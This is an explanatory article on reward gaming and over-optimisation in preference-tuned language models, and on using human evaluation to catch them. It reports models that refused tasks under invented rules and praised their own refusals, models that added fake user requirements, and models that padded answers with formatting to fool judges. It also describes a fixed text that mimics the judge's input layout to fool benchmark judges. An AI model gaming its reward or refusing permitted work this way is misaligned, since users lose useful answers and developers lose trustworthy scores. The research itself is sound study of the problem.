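# Human evaluation as a check on reward gaming in preference-tuned language models

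## How can a preference-tuned model score higher without answering better?

Preference tuning trains a language model, a program that writes text one word or word-piece at a time, on comparisons between answers. Before this stage, the model has learned to continue text from the web and, usually, to imitate example answers that people wrote. In preference tuning, a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one picked.

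Training needs far more judgments than people can give, so an automatic scorer is used instead. The score can rise because the answers improved or because the model learned to produce something the scorer wrongly rewards, and the score alone is not enough to tell which happened. One way to find out is human evaluation, in which people compare the tuned model's answers with those of a baseline, usually the same model before tuning.

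### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, in which the language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an update made high-scoring answers more probable. This last step ran on about 31,000 prompts and used no human labels.

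The reward model learns from pairs. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer that the rater preferred, $y_l$ for the other one, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. Training minimises

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 means 73 percent, and a lead of 3 means 95 percent. The loss contains nothing about why the rater preferred an answer. Any feature that helps to predict the choice lowers it, whether or not the feature has anything to do with quality.

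The reinforcement learning step then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the output distribution of $\pi$ has moved from it. The divergence is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the output.

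Rafailov and colleagues introduced the other main form of preference tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO). It pursues the same objective without a separate reward model by training the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The problem persists without the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of deterioration under DPO and two related methods, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

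In either form, a developer can also get the comparisons from an automatic judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the training signal then inherits the judge's blind spots and biases.

### Score, verdict and quality

In their paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that people often confuse. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the score used in training, or proxy score. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the judgment of ordinary raters, who usually work alone and under time pressure. $R^{*}$ is true quality, which is what the developer wants. For a computer program, $R^{*}$ might be whether it passes a full set of tests, $R^{\text{human}}$ whether a programmer with ten minutes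 to check it thinks it is correct, and $R^{\text{train}}$ whether it passes the two easiest tests.

The training score is an imperfect substitute for human raters, who cannot judge every answer during training. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other raters 69.6 percent of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the raters agreed with one another, about 73 percent. But accuracy on everyday pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on pairs that differ in one irrelevant feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs by rewriting answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as constant as they could. The preferences of the models they tested conflicted with the majority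 of three human raters in 39.4 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

The raters' verdict is itself a proxy for quality. Raters with little time take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Ouyang and colleagues also note that their raters had not written the prompts, so they could only guess what the user had wanted.

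Judging the quality of an answer directly takes a lot of work. A label reliable enough to count as ground truth requires several experts working without a time limit, or a thorough test suite. For some requests, such as ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career, there may be no ground truth, and careful human judgment is the closest substitute.

Because the reward model learns from raters, it inherits their weaknesses and adds errors of its own. Human evaluation is good at catching the added errors but bad at catching the inherited ones. If raters are swayed by confident rhetoric, the reward model learns to score rhetoric highly, the tuned model produces more of it, and the next group of raters may well approve.

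### Reward gaming and over-optimisation

Reward gaming means raising the proxy score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Many authors call it reward hacking. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) avoids that term because it also covers tampering, where a system alters the code that computes its reward. A model can game its reward without intending to cheat, because training makes high-scoring answers more probable regardless of why they scored high.

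Over-optimisation is training against a proxy score past the point where true quality stops rising or begins to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the term only when a higher proxy score means lower true quality.

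How much training a reward model can support depends on how many comparisons went into it, and Aouad and colleagues put a formula to this. They assume that the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. They then prove that the average gain over the starting model cannot exceed

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. While $K$ is the smaller, moving further from the starting model can still improve the answers. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, further movement cannot raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. Logarithms grow slowly, so ten times as many comparisons extend the useful range of $K$ by only about 2.3.

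In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. However, the "true" preferences in those experiments came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The fit therefore shows how a small reward model diverges from a large one, but not how either diverges from human preferences.

### Where misplaced reward comes from

Pang and colleagues describe three ways a reward model can end up giving high scores to bad text. Their demonstrations used small, specialised models, so they show that each failure can happen but not how often it happens in large models.

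**Noise-induced spurious correlation** starts with mistakes in the labels. Suppose raters of negotiation dialogues carelessly mark every long paragraph as effective. The reward model will then favour length, and the tuned model will write long paragraphs whether or not they make sense. To see how few mistakes can cause this, Pang and colleagues turned Sudoku into a text-completion task, which let them control every label. They marked 500 invalid grids as valid in a set of a million examples. Those 500 were the only examples that ended in the digit 7.

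The resulting reward model classified 99.3 percent of held-out examples correctly, but it also accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85 percent of the generated grids ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while fewer than 15 percent of the grids were valid. A model that imitated the examples marked valid, including those marked wrongly, got 74.7 percent right.

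Real preference data contain far more noise than one label in 2,000. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds that noise is pervasive in public preference datasets, whatever the source of the labels, and warns that reward models tend to memorise incorrect labels. The Sudoku errors were all in the same direction, though, and errors in mixed directions may not do as much damage.

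**Naturally occurring spurious correlation** can mislead a reward model even when the annotations contain no mistakes. In a set of Chinese-to-English translations, expert annotators had marked 98.3 percent of ellipses ("...") as free of error. Pang and colleagues trained a reward model on these annotations and tuned a translation system against it. The share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning. In another run, the rewarded word was "conduct", and the system wrote of a newspaper that had "been able to conduct the military information".

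Lists may play a similar role in current reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that, in a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, raters chose the answer with list-style formatting 65.5 percent of the time when only one of the two answers had it. Some of this preference is probably justified. On the rewritten pairs, reward models and people disagreed about structure only about 15 percent of the time, compared with more than half the time for jargon and for vagueness.

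**Covariate shift** occurs when the tuned model produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as the core of the problem, because a reward model can predict well on the answers it learned from and still fail on those the tuned model produces. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser to be faithful to every article in a group of news stories. The shortest summary in the reward data had seven tokens (words or word-pieces). After training, more than 90 percent of the summaries had two or fewer, because a nearly empty summary contradicts none of the articles.

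Tuning a translation system on BLEURT, a learned quality score, raised its overall BLEURT score from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of long passages became more and more repetitive. BLEURT's training data contained hardly any repetitive text, and it scored heavily repetitive translations at 42.7 and ordinary ones at 42.3.

If a developer penalises one of these faults, the model may develop another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when the model was tuned without the length penalty, so the penalty was the cause.

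Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed collection of prompts and answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that only moved the bias, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The evaluator has to look at new answers from the tuned model.

### Three instruments

There are three common instruments for judging those new answers, and they measure different things.

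*Benchmarks with fixed answers*, such as MMLU, compare the model's replies with an answer key. They come closest to measuring correctness, but only for questions that can have a key. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of what customers did with their models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Human preference and benchmark scores can also move in opposite directions. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, yet the plain version of the tuning procedure lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training greatly reduced those losses.

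*Benchmarks scored by an automatic judge* have no answer key. In Arena-Hard-Auto, a judge language model compares the tested model's answers to 500 questions with those of a fixed baseline. The score is a win rate, the share of comparisons the tested model wins, and it looks just like the result of a human study.

A judge can penalize a change in tone far more than a factual error. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a high-scoring model's answers and had them judged again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13 percent, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96 percent.

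In *human evaluation*, people read the answers and judge them. This measures $R^{\text{human}}$ directly, while an automatic judge estimates it. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) calls human annotation the gold standard and attributes the widespread use of automatic judges to the cost of human ratings.

Feuer and colleagues compared how four leaderboards ranked eight leading models. The two with fixed answers, LiveBench and HELM, correlated at 0.94. The two based on preference, Arena-Hard and the publicly voted Chatbot Arena, correlated at 0.81. Correlations between a leaderboard in one group and a leaderboard in the other ranged from 0.40 to 0.68. Eight models is a small sample, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that preference and correctness are partly separate.

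The 0.81 is weaker support for automatic judges than it may seem, because it comes from models that different companies built in different ways. A judge's score is harder to trust when the model was tuned against a scorer with the same preferences, since both scores can rise for the same bad reason. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job and share weaknesses such as spurious correlations. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises researchers to check for improvement on independent tests as well as under the reward model used in training.

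### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a developer knows how the proxy score changed during tuning, has a human comparison of the tuned model with the baseline, and has ground truth for at least some prompts. Four patterns matter most.

| Proxy score | Human verdict | Correctness | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises, or no ground truth available | The answers improved in ways that raters can see, as with InstructGPT |
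| Rises | Flat | Any | Reward gaming, or a study too small to detect a real gain |
| Rises | Falls | Any | Over-optimisation: training went on too long or moved too far from the starting model |
| Rises | Rises | Does not rise | The answers became more convincing without becoming more correct, as Wen and colleagues found in question answering and programming |

A flat result from human evaluation is the easiest to misread, because chance can hide a modest improvement when there are few comparisons. It is evidence of gaming only if the study was large enough to detect the gain implied by the proxy score. When both columns rise, the first and last patterns can't be told apart without ground truth.

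## What happened when people rated models at rising levels of optimisation?

Summarisation research provided the early evidence that people could see a model getting worse while its score went up. The experiments of 2017 and 2020 used models far weaker than today's, so their numbers are only of historical interest. Researchers still use the same method, which is to tune several versions of a model against the same scorer, each further than the last, and have people rate all of them.

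### A word-overlap score as the reward

ROUGE measures how much of a summary's wording also appears in a reference summary written by a person. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used it as a training reward. They built three summarisers for news articles. They trained the first to imitate the reference summaries. The second started from the first, and they trained it further by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L, a version of the metric that takes word order into account. The third combined both objectives.

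To test whether higher ROUGE scores meant better summaries, they picked 100 test articles at random and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Five workers scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
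| ROUGE reward | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE came last on both human scores. Its summary of a story about the racing driver Jenson Button ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, while the imitation model's more fluent summary scored 41.58. A year later, *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only model out of its results table because the model's summaries were hard to read.

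The combined model beat imitation on all three measures, so training on ROUGE was not always harmful. But the workers judged only writing and coverage, not accuracy, and the combined model's summary of the same story called Button the "team mate" in a passage about two other drivers.

### The curve from human raters

Three models are too few to show when training on a score begins to hurt. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, traced the whole course, with a reward model in place of ROUGE. They worked at OpenAI with posts from the discussion site Reddit, whose authors had added short summaries of their own. The experiment had four steps:

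1. The team trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to imitate the authors' summaries. This was the baseline.
2. Raters whom the team had trained compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned from their choices. The curve uses an early version of it, which had seen about three quarters of the comparisons eventually collected.
3. The team tuned several copies of the baseline against this one reward model, each with a different KL penalty $\beta$. The weaker the penalty, the stronger the optimisation.
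4. Raters compared summaries from each tuned model with the reference summaries, which gave a human win rate for every level of optimisation.

The win rate rose under light optimisation. With more optimisation, it fell short of what the reward model predicted, and then it dropped. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the raters' preferences, so models with higher scores produced summaries that people preferred less often.

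The drop was largest far from the baseline. Three models tuned against this reward model with penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 reached KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19. The team's final models stopped at 18 and 14, while the over-optimised model whose samples the paper prints reached 250.

Those samples are easy to recognise as bad. One Reddit user wanted to learn gymnastics, and the model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight printed samples contain three question marks in a row and the word "pls", and six contain the word "stubbornly". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

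Random error in the reward model cannot explain such a drop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a short argument. Suppose the proxy score $\hat{X}$ is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then the expected quality of an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X}=\hat{x}] = \hat{x}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

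If noise and quality vary equally, each point of proxy score brings half a point of quality. Quality therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it still rises. A curve that turns down must have another cause, and the main one the paper proposes is covariate shift.

### The same test without training

Stiennon and colleagues also ran a simpler test, best-of-N. The baseline writes N summaries of a post, a scorer rates them, and only the top one goes to the human raters. A larger N means stronger optimisation. Since the baseline never changes, the learning algorithm cannot have caused a bad result.

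They tried values of N up to 2,048 with ROUGE and with three reward models. With all three reward models, people's preference climbed higher and peaked later than with ROUGE. ROUGE was therefore the worse target, though optimising a reward model too hard also lowered people's preference.

This test also shows why KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing methods. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is only 6.6 at N = 2,048. At equal average reward, raters found best-of-N and reinforcement learning about equally good, although reinforcement learning had diverged further from the baseline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found the same with simulated raters. Curves from different methods are easier to compare when the horizontal axis shows the proxy score.

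### Agreement with people after tuning

A metric that matches human judgments of a baseline model's answers may not match human judgments of the tuned model's. Stiennon and colleagues measured this on pairs of summaries, each pair written by a single model. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with a human rater, with standard errors.

| Judge | Pairs from the 6.7B baseline | Pairs from the 6.7B tuned model |
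|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 60.4 ± 5.9 |
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 62.3 ± 2.1 |
| 1.3B reward model | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 57.4 ± 2.0 |
| ROUGE | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 49.9 ± 2.1 |
| Summary length | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 55.8 ± 2.2 |

Every automatic metric agreed with human raters less often on the tuned model's summaries, and the raters also agreed less often with one another. The pairs had become harder to judge, probably because both summaries were now decent. The larger reward model still agreed with raters about as often as they agreed with one another. ROUGE's agreement with raters fell seven points to chance level, and choosing the longer summary now predicted human preference better. An automatic metric therefore needs to be checked again against human ratings of the tuned model's own answers.

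### Why rate several checkpoints?

Suppose people compare only the final checkpoint (the last copy of the model saved during training) with the baseline, and the win rate is 50 percent. Training may never have helped, or it may have helped a good deal and then undone the gain. A final win rate of 56 percent is ambiguous too, because the rate may have been 62 percent halfway through.

Ratings of several checkpoints separate these cases and make other explanations less likely. Strict raters or difficult prompts would affect every checkpoint, so they cannot produce ratings that rise and then fall.

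The usual training records cannot replace human evaluation. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that during over-optimisation the reward keeps rising and the KL divergence can stay within its limit, as in a healthy run. It also asserts that production teams often skip independent evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty, which takes a lot of compute. Checkpoints from a single run may work just as well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, true quality, as scored by a simulated rater, depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. According to the paper, this result could be sensitive to training settings.

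### Replacing the raters with a gold model

Plotting human ratings against optimisation takes many judgments per point, and the differences between neighbouring points can be small. To avoid collecting so many judgments, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and defined its score as true quality. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score as optimisation increased.

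Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-N and the second for reinforcement learning. Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the KL penalty. A larger $\alpha$ means faster early gains, and a larger $\beta$ means they fade sooner. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

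Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The top of the curve is broad. Under the reinforcement learning formula, a model at half the peak's KL divergence has 95 percent of the maximum gain, and one at twice the peak's divergence has 92 percent. The gain disappears entirely only at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence.

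Locating the exact peak with a human study is therefore hard, but seldom necessary. Rating widely spaced checkpoints, say at doubling KL divergences, is enough to find the region around the peak. If raters cannot tell two good checkpoints apart, the earlier one is the safer choice. Some of the lead of the checkpoint with the highest win rate is also due to luck, so estimating its true win rate requires a fresh set of ratings.

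The peak depends on the particular reward model and its training data, and the gold method made this easy to study. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The peak came at almost the same KL divergence whether the model being tuned had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters.

All of this assumes that the gold model behaves like people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make it much larger than the proxy, to imitate human preferences too complex for the proxy to capture. But the gold model in the original experiments always produced the same result for the same pair, while people's judgments vary. It also had the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, and the paper concedes that correlation between reward models might prevent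 the results from carrying over to real settings.

The largest omission is the raters' own mistakes. People sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, whereas a gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gold curves can therefore show the errors that a reward model adds to its raters' judgments, but not the errors it learns from them. This limitation is easy to miss. *Evaluation Blindness*, for example, describes the gold labels as human preference, although a reward model produced them.

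### Curves with real raters since 2023

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions and collected human comparisons of its answers to 10,000 instructions. They then optimised the model in three ways: reinforcement learning, best-of-N, and further training on best-of-N answers. Sixteen crowdworkers, chosen from 34 by a qualification test, compared the resulting answers with those from OpenAI's Davinci003 model.

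As optimisation increased, the human win rates rose and then fell, as they had in 2020. The baseline won 44 percent of its comparisons, and the best reinforcement learning model won 55 percent. Best-of-16 won 51 percent, and best-of-1,024 did no better with 64 times as many candidates. Answer length may explain some of the early rise, because the raters liked longer answers and best-of-16 increased the average length from 278 to 570 characters.

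Dubois and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a single GPT-4 prompt in place of human raters, both for the training comparisons and for the evaluation. The decline disappeared, and best-of-1,024 now looked much better than reinforcement learning, the reverse of what people had found. The GPT-4 judge agreed with human raters 65 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (66 percent), so checking agreement on individual pairs would not have revealed a problem.

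The absence of a decline may have been real. GPT-4 was far more consistent than the crowdworkers, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce weaker reward models, which are easier to over-optimise. When people rated a model trained on the GPT-4 labels, it won 50 percent of comparisons, compared with 44 percent for the baseline. The experiment changed the training labels and the evaluator together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the difference. A simulated crowd of 13 prompts with random errors added did reproduce the decline.

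Rating one model on 805 instructions cost $242, so rating models at ten levels of optimisation would cost about $2,400, which many research groups can afford.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public launch, raters compared each version side by side with earlier ones, and every new version won. After the launch, the team tested eight versions on randomly chosen users for seven days each, and seven of the versions increased engagement. The team also evaluated intermediate checkpoints with a second preference model that was not used in the reinforcement learning reward.

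The almost unbroken gains are consistent with the earlier curves. Nie and colleagues collected new data and trained new reward models for each version, so they never optimised steadily harder against a single reward model. Engagement also measures whether people keep chatting, not whether the answers are good.

Simulations support the idea that retraining the reward model delays over-optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold model and found that over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but improvements levelled off after three rounds. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the model's answers become less varied, which limits further gains even where retraining reduces reward hacking.

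### Can reward-model accuracy replace the curve?

Testing the reward model on a fixed set of human comparisons is cheaper than having people rate tuned models, but accuracy on such a set only partly predicts how the tuned models will perform. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the model tuned against it was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different amounts of over-optimisation.

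Part of the reason is that accuracy depends only on which answer scored higher, not on the size of the gap. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives the starting model's answers nearly equal scores.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tuned the same language model against different reward models and put the resulting models to a public vote on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, tended to produce language models that did worse in the vote.

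Frick and colleagues also ran a best-of-N test on questions with objective answers, drawing up to 32 responses per prompt. On a set of programming problems, many reward models picked worse programs as the number of candidates grew. One of them, InternLM2-7B-Reward, scored the correct program above an incorrect one only 44 percent of the time, although its average across five subjects was 60 percent.

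Researchers have since tried to build benchmarks that predict over-optimisation directly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several comparisons per prompt, with answers from a variety of models, and pairing answers that differ in little besides correctness. But benchmarks that tracked the degree of over-optimisation extremely closely were worse at predicting some kinds of performance after tuning, so Kim and colleagues advise against designing a benchmark solely to track over-optimisation.

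## What do people catch that automatic judges and benchmarks miss?

Developers often train a model against one automatic judge and then report its score on a benchmark graded by another, so a model can go through both stages without anyone reading what it writes. In several documented cases, this produced excellent scores for answers that were plainly useless or wrong.

### Refusals that scored as good writing

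Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether a judge that reasons before it scores provides a better training signal. They followed the design of the gold-model experiments, using a large model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge that stood in for human preference and scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges output a score immediately, while reasoning judges first write an analysis, which they learned to do by imitating the gold judge's analyses.

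The team then tuned three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges and had the gold judge score the results on 1,000 new prompts. Non-reasoning judges led to ordinary over-optimisation. The scores these judges gave climbed, in most runs to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores rose and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. On a plot this looks like a healthy run, because the proxy score and the score that defines true quality rise together.

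Liu and colleagues then read 100 answers from one of these models, a Llama-3.1-8B tuned against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In all of them, the Llama model refused the task, made up a rule that forbade exactly what the user had asked for, and added a note praising the refusal as correct.

The gold judge gave such answers high marks even though its prompt contained rules against this kind of trick, which the team had seen in preliminary runs. The team later added rules aimed at this exact pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

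The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. In Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, and the prompts differ from those in training. The Llama model scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2), both far more capable models. It scored 39.1 percent on the hard-prompts part.

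The team tuned another Llama model against a judge that compares pairs of answers. The model scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Its answers included extra requirements presented as the user's own. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine, which favoured the answer that met them.

All of this is based on the authors' own reading of the answers. No independent raters compared them with a baseline's, so there is no human win rate. The conclusion hardly depends on one, because a user who asks for a story and gets a refusal has nothing to use. Reasoning judges do not always lead to this result. The two Qwen models the team tuned in the same way did not reach comparable benchmark scores.

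### Wrong answers marked as correct

An automatic judge can fail even when it is given the correct answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes such a failure, which happened by accident during research on another topic. Su was tuning Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o received the reference answer to each question and judged whether the model's response matched it.

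After about 400 training steps, judged accuracy jumped from about 5 percent to about 95 percent on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, which Su had kept out of training. None of the project's other 15 runs, which used different models or rewards, behaved like this.

Su then searched each response for the reference answer or its main words, using a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training.

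| Model | Judged correct | Contains the reference answer | Share of "correct" answers that lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 5.3% | 8.0% | 12% |
| After tuning | 31.3% | 6.7% | 85% |

Judged accuracy in this sample is far below the 95 percent on the training curve, and Su does not explain the difference. Either way, the model's responses had become longer, with headings, bold type, bullet points and made-up "key context" sections, but the model had not become better at answering the questions.

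Running the judge again would not have exposed its error, because repeated grading measures only how consistent a judge is. Su reran it five times, and the score stayed between 32 and 34 percent.

To test the effect of formatting, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to the untuned model's answers without changing the content. Judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3 to 17.3 percent. Some of that rise could come from facts that GPT-4o corrected, since Su reports no string search on the rewritten answers to rule this out.

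The string search on the original answers exposed the gaming without any human ratings. But someone ran it only because the curve had jumped absurdly, and a slow climb from 5 to 31 percent might have been mistaken for learning.

### One fixed text for every question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) set out to fool automatic judges. They built a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the instruction. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, and a formula corrects the win rate for answer length. The best null model had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for the highest verified real model at the time.

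Fixed texts that only asked for a high mark had win rates below 1 percent. The successful text imitated the layout in which the judge receives answers, so the judge could not tell which text came from which model. Zheng and colleagues wrote it without using the benchmark's instructions. The same method scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, another benchmark with an automatic judge.

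AlpacaEval's length correction raised the null model's win rate above the uncorrected 76.9 percent because the model's text was short.

Zheng and colleagues made the safe assumption that people would never prefer such a text, and did not ask any. Their judge is now old, but some recent ones have a similar weakness. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), one current judge accepted a single symbol as the correct answer to 84.7 percent of problems, while another accepted each near-empty answer on at most 1.5 percent of problems. A developer can try a few such texts on a judge before training starts, with almost no effort.

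People designed the null model, but the Llama model's refusals came out of training without anyone intending them. A developer can therefore end up with much the same problem without trying to cheat.

### Why may a second judge not help?

If one judge has a blind spot, an obvious remedy is to consult several. How well that works depends on whether their errors are independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave 1,133 pairs of answers with known labels to ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as

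$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each chose the right answer 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. If two judges are each wrong 8 percent of the time, that correlation means that when one errs, the other also errs in about 60 percent of cases.

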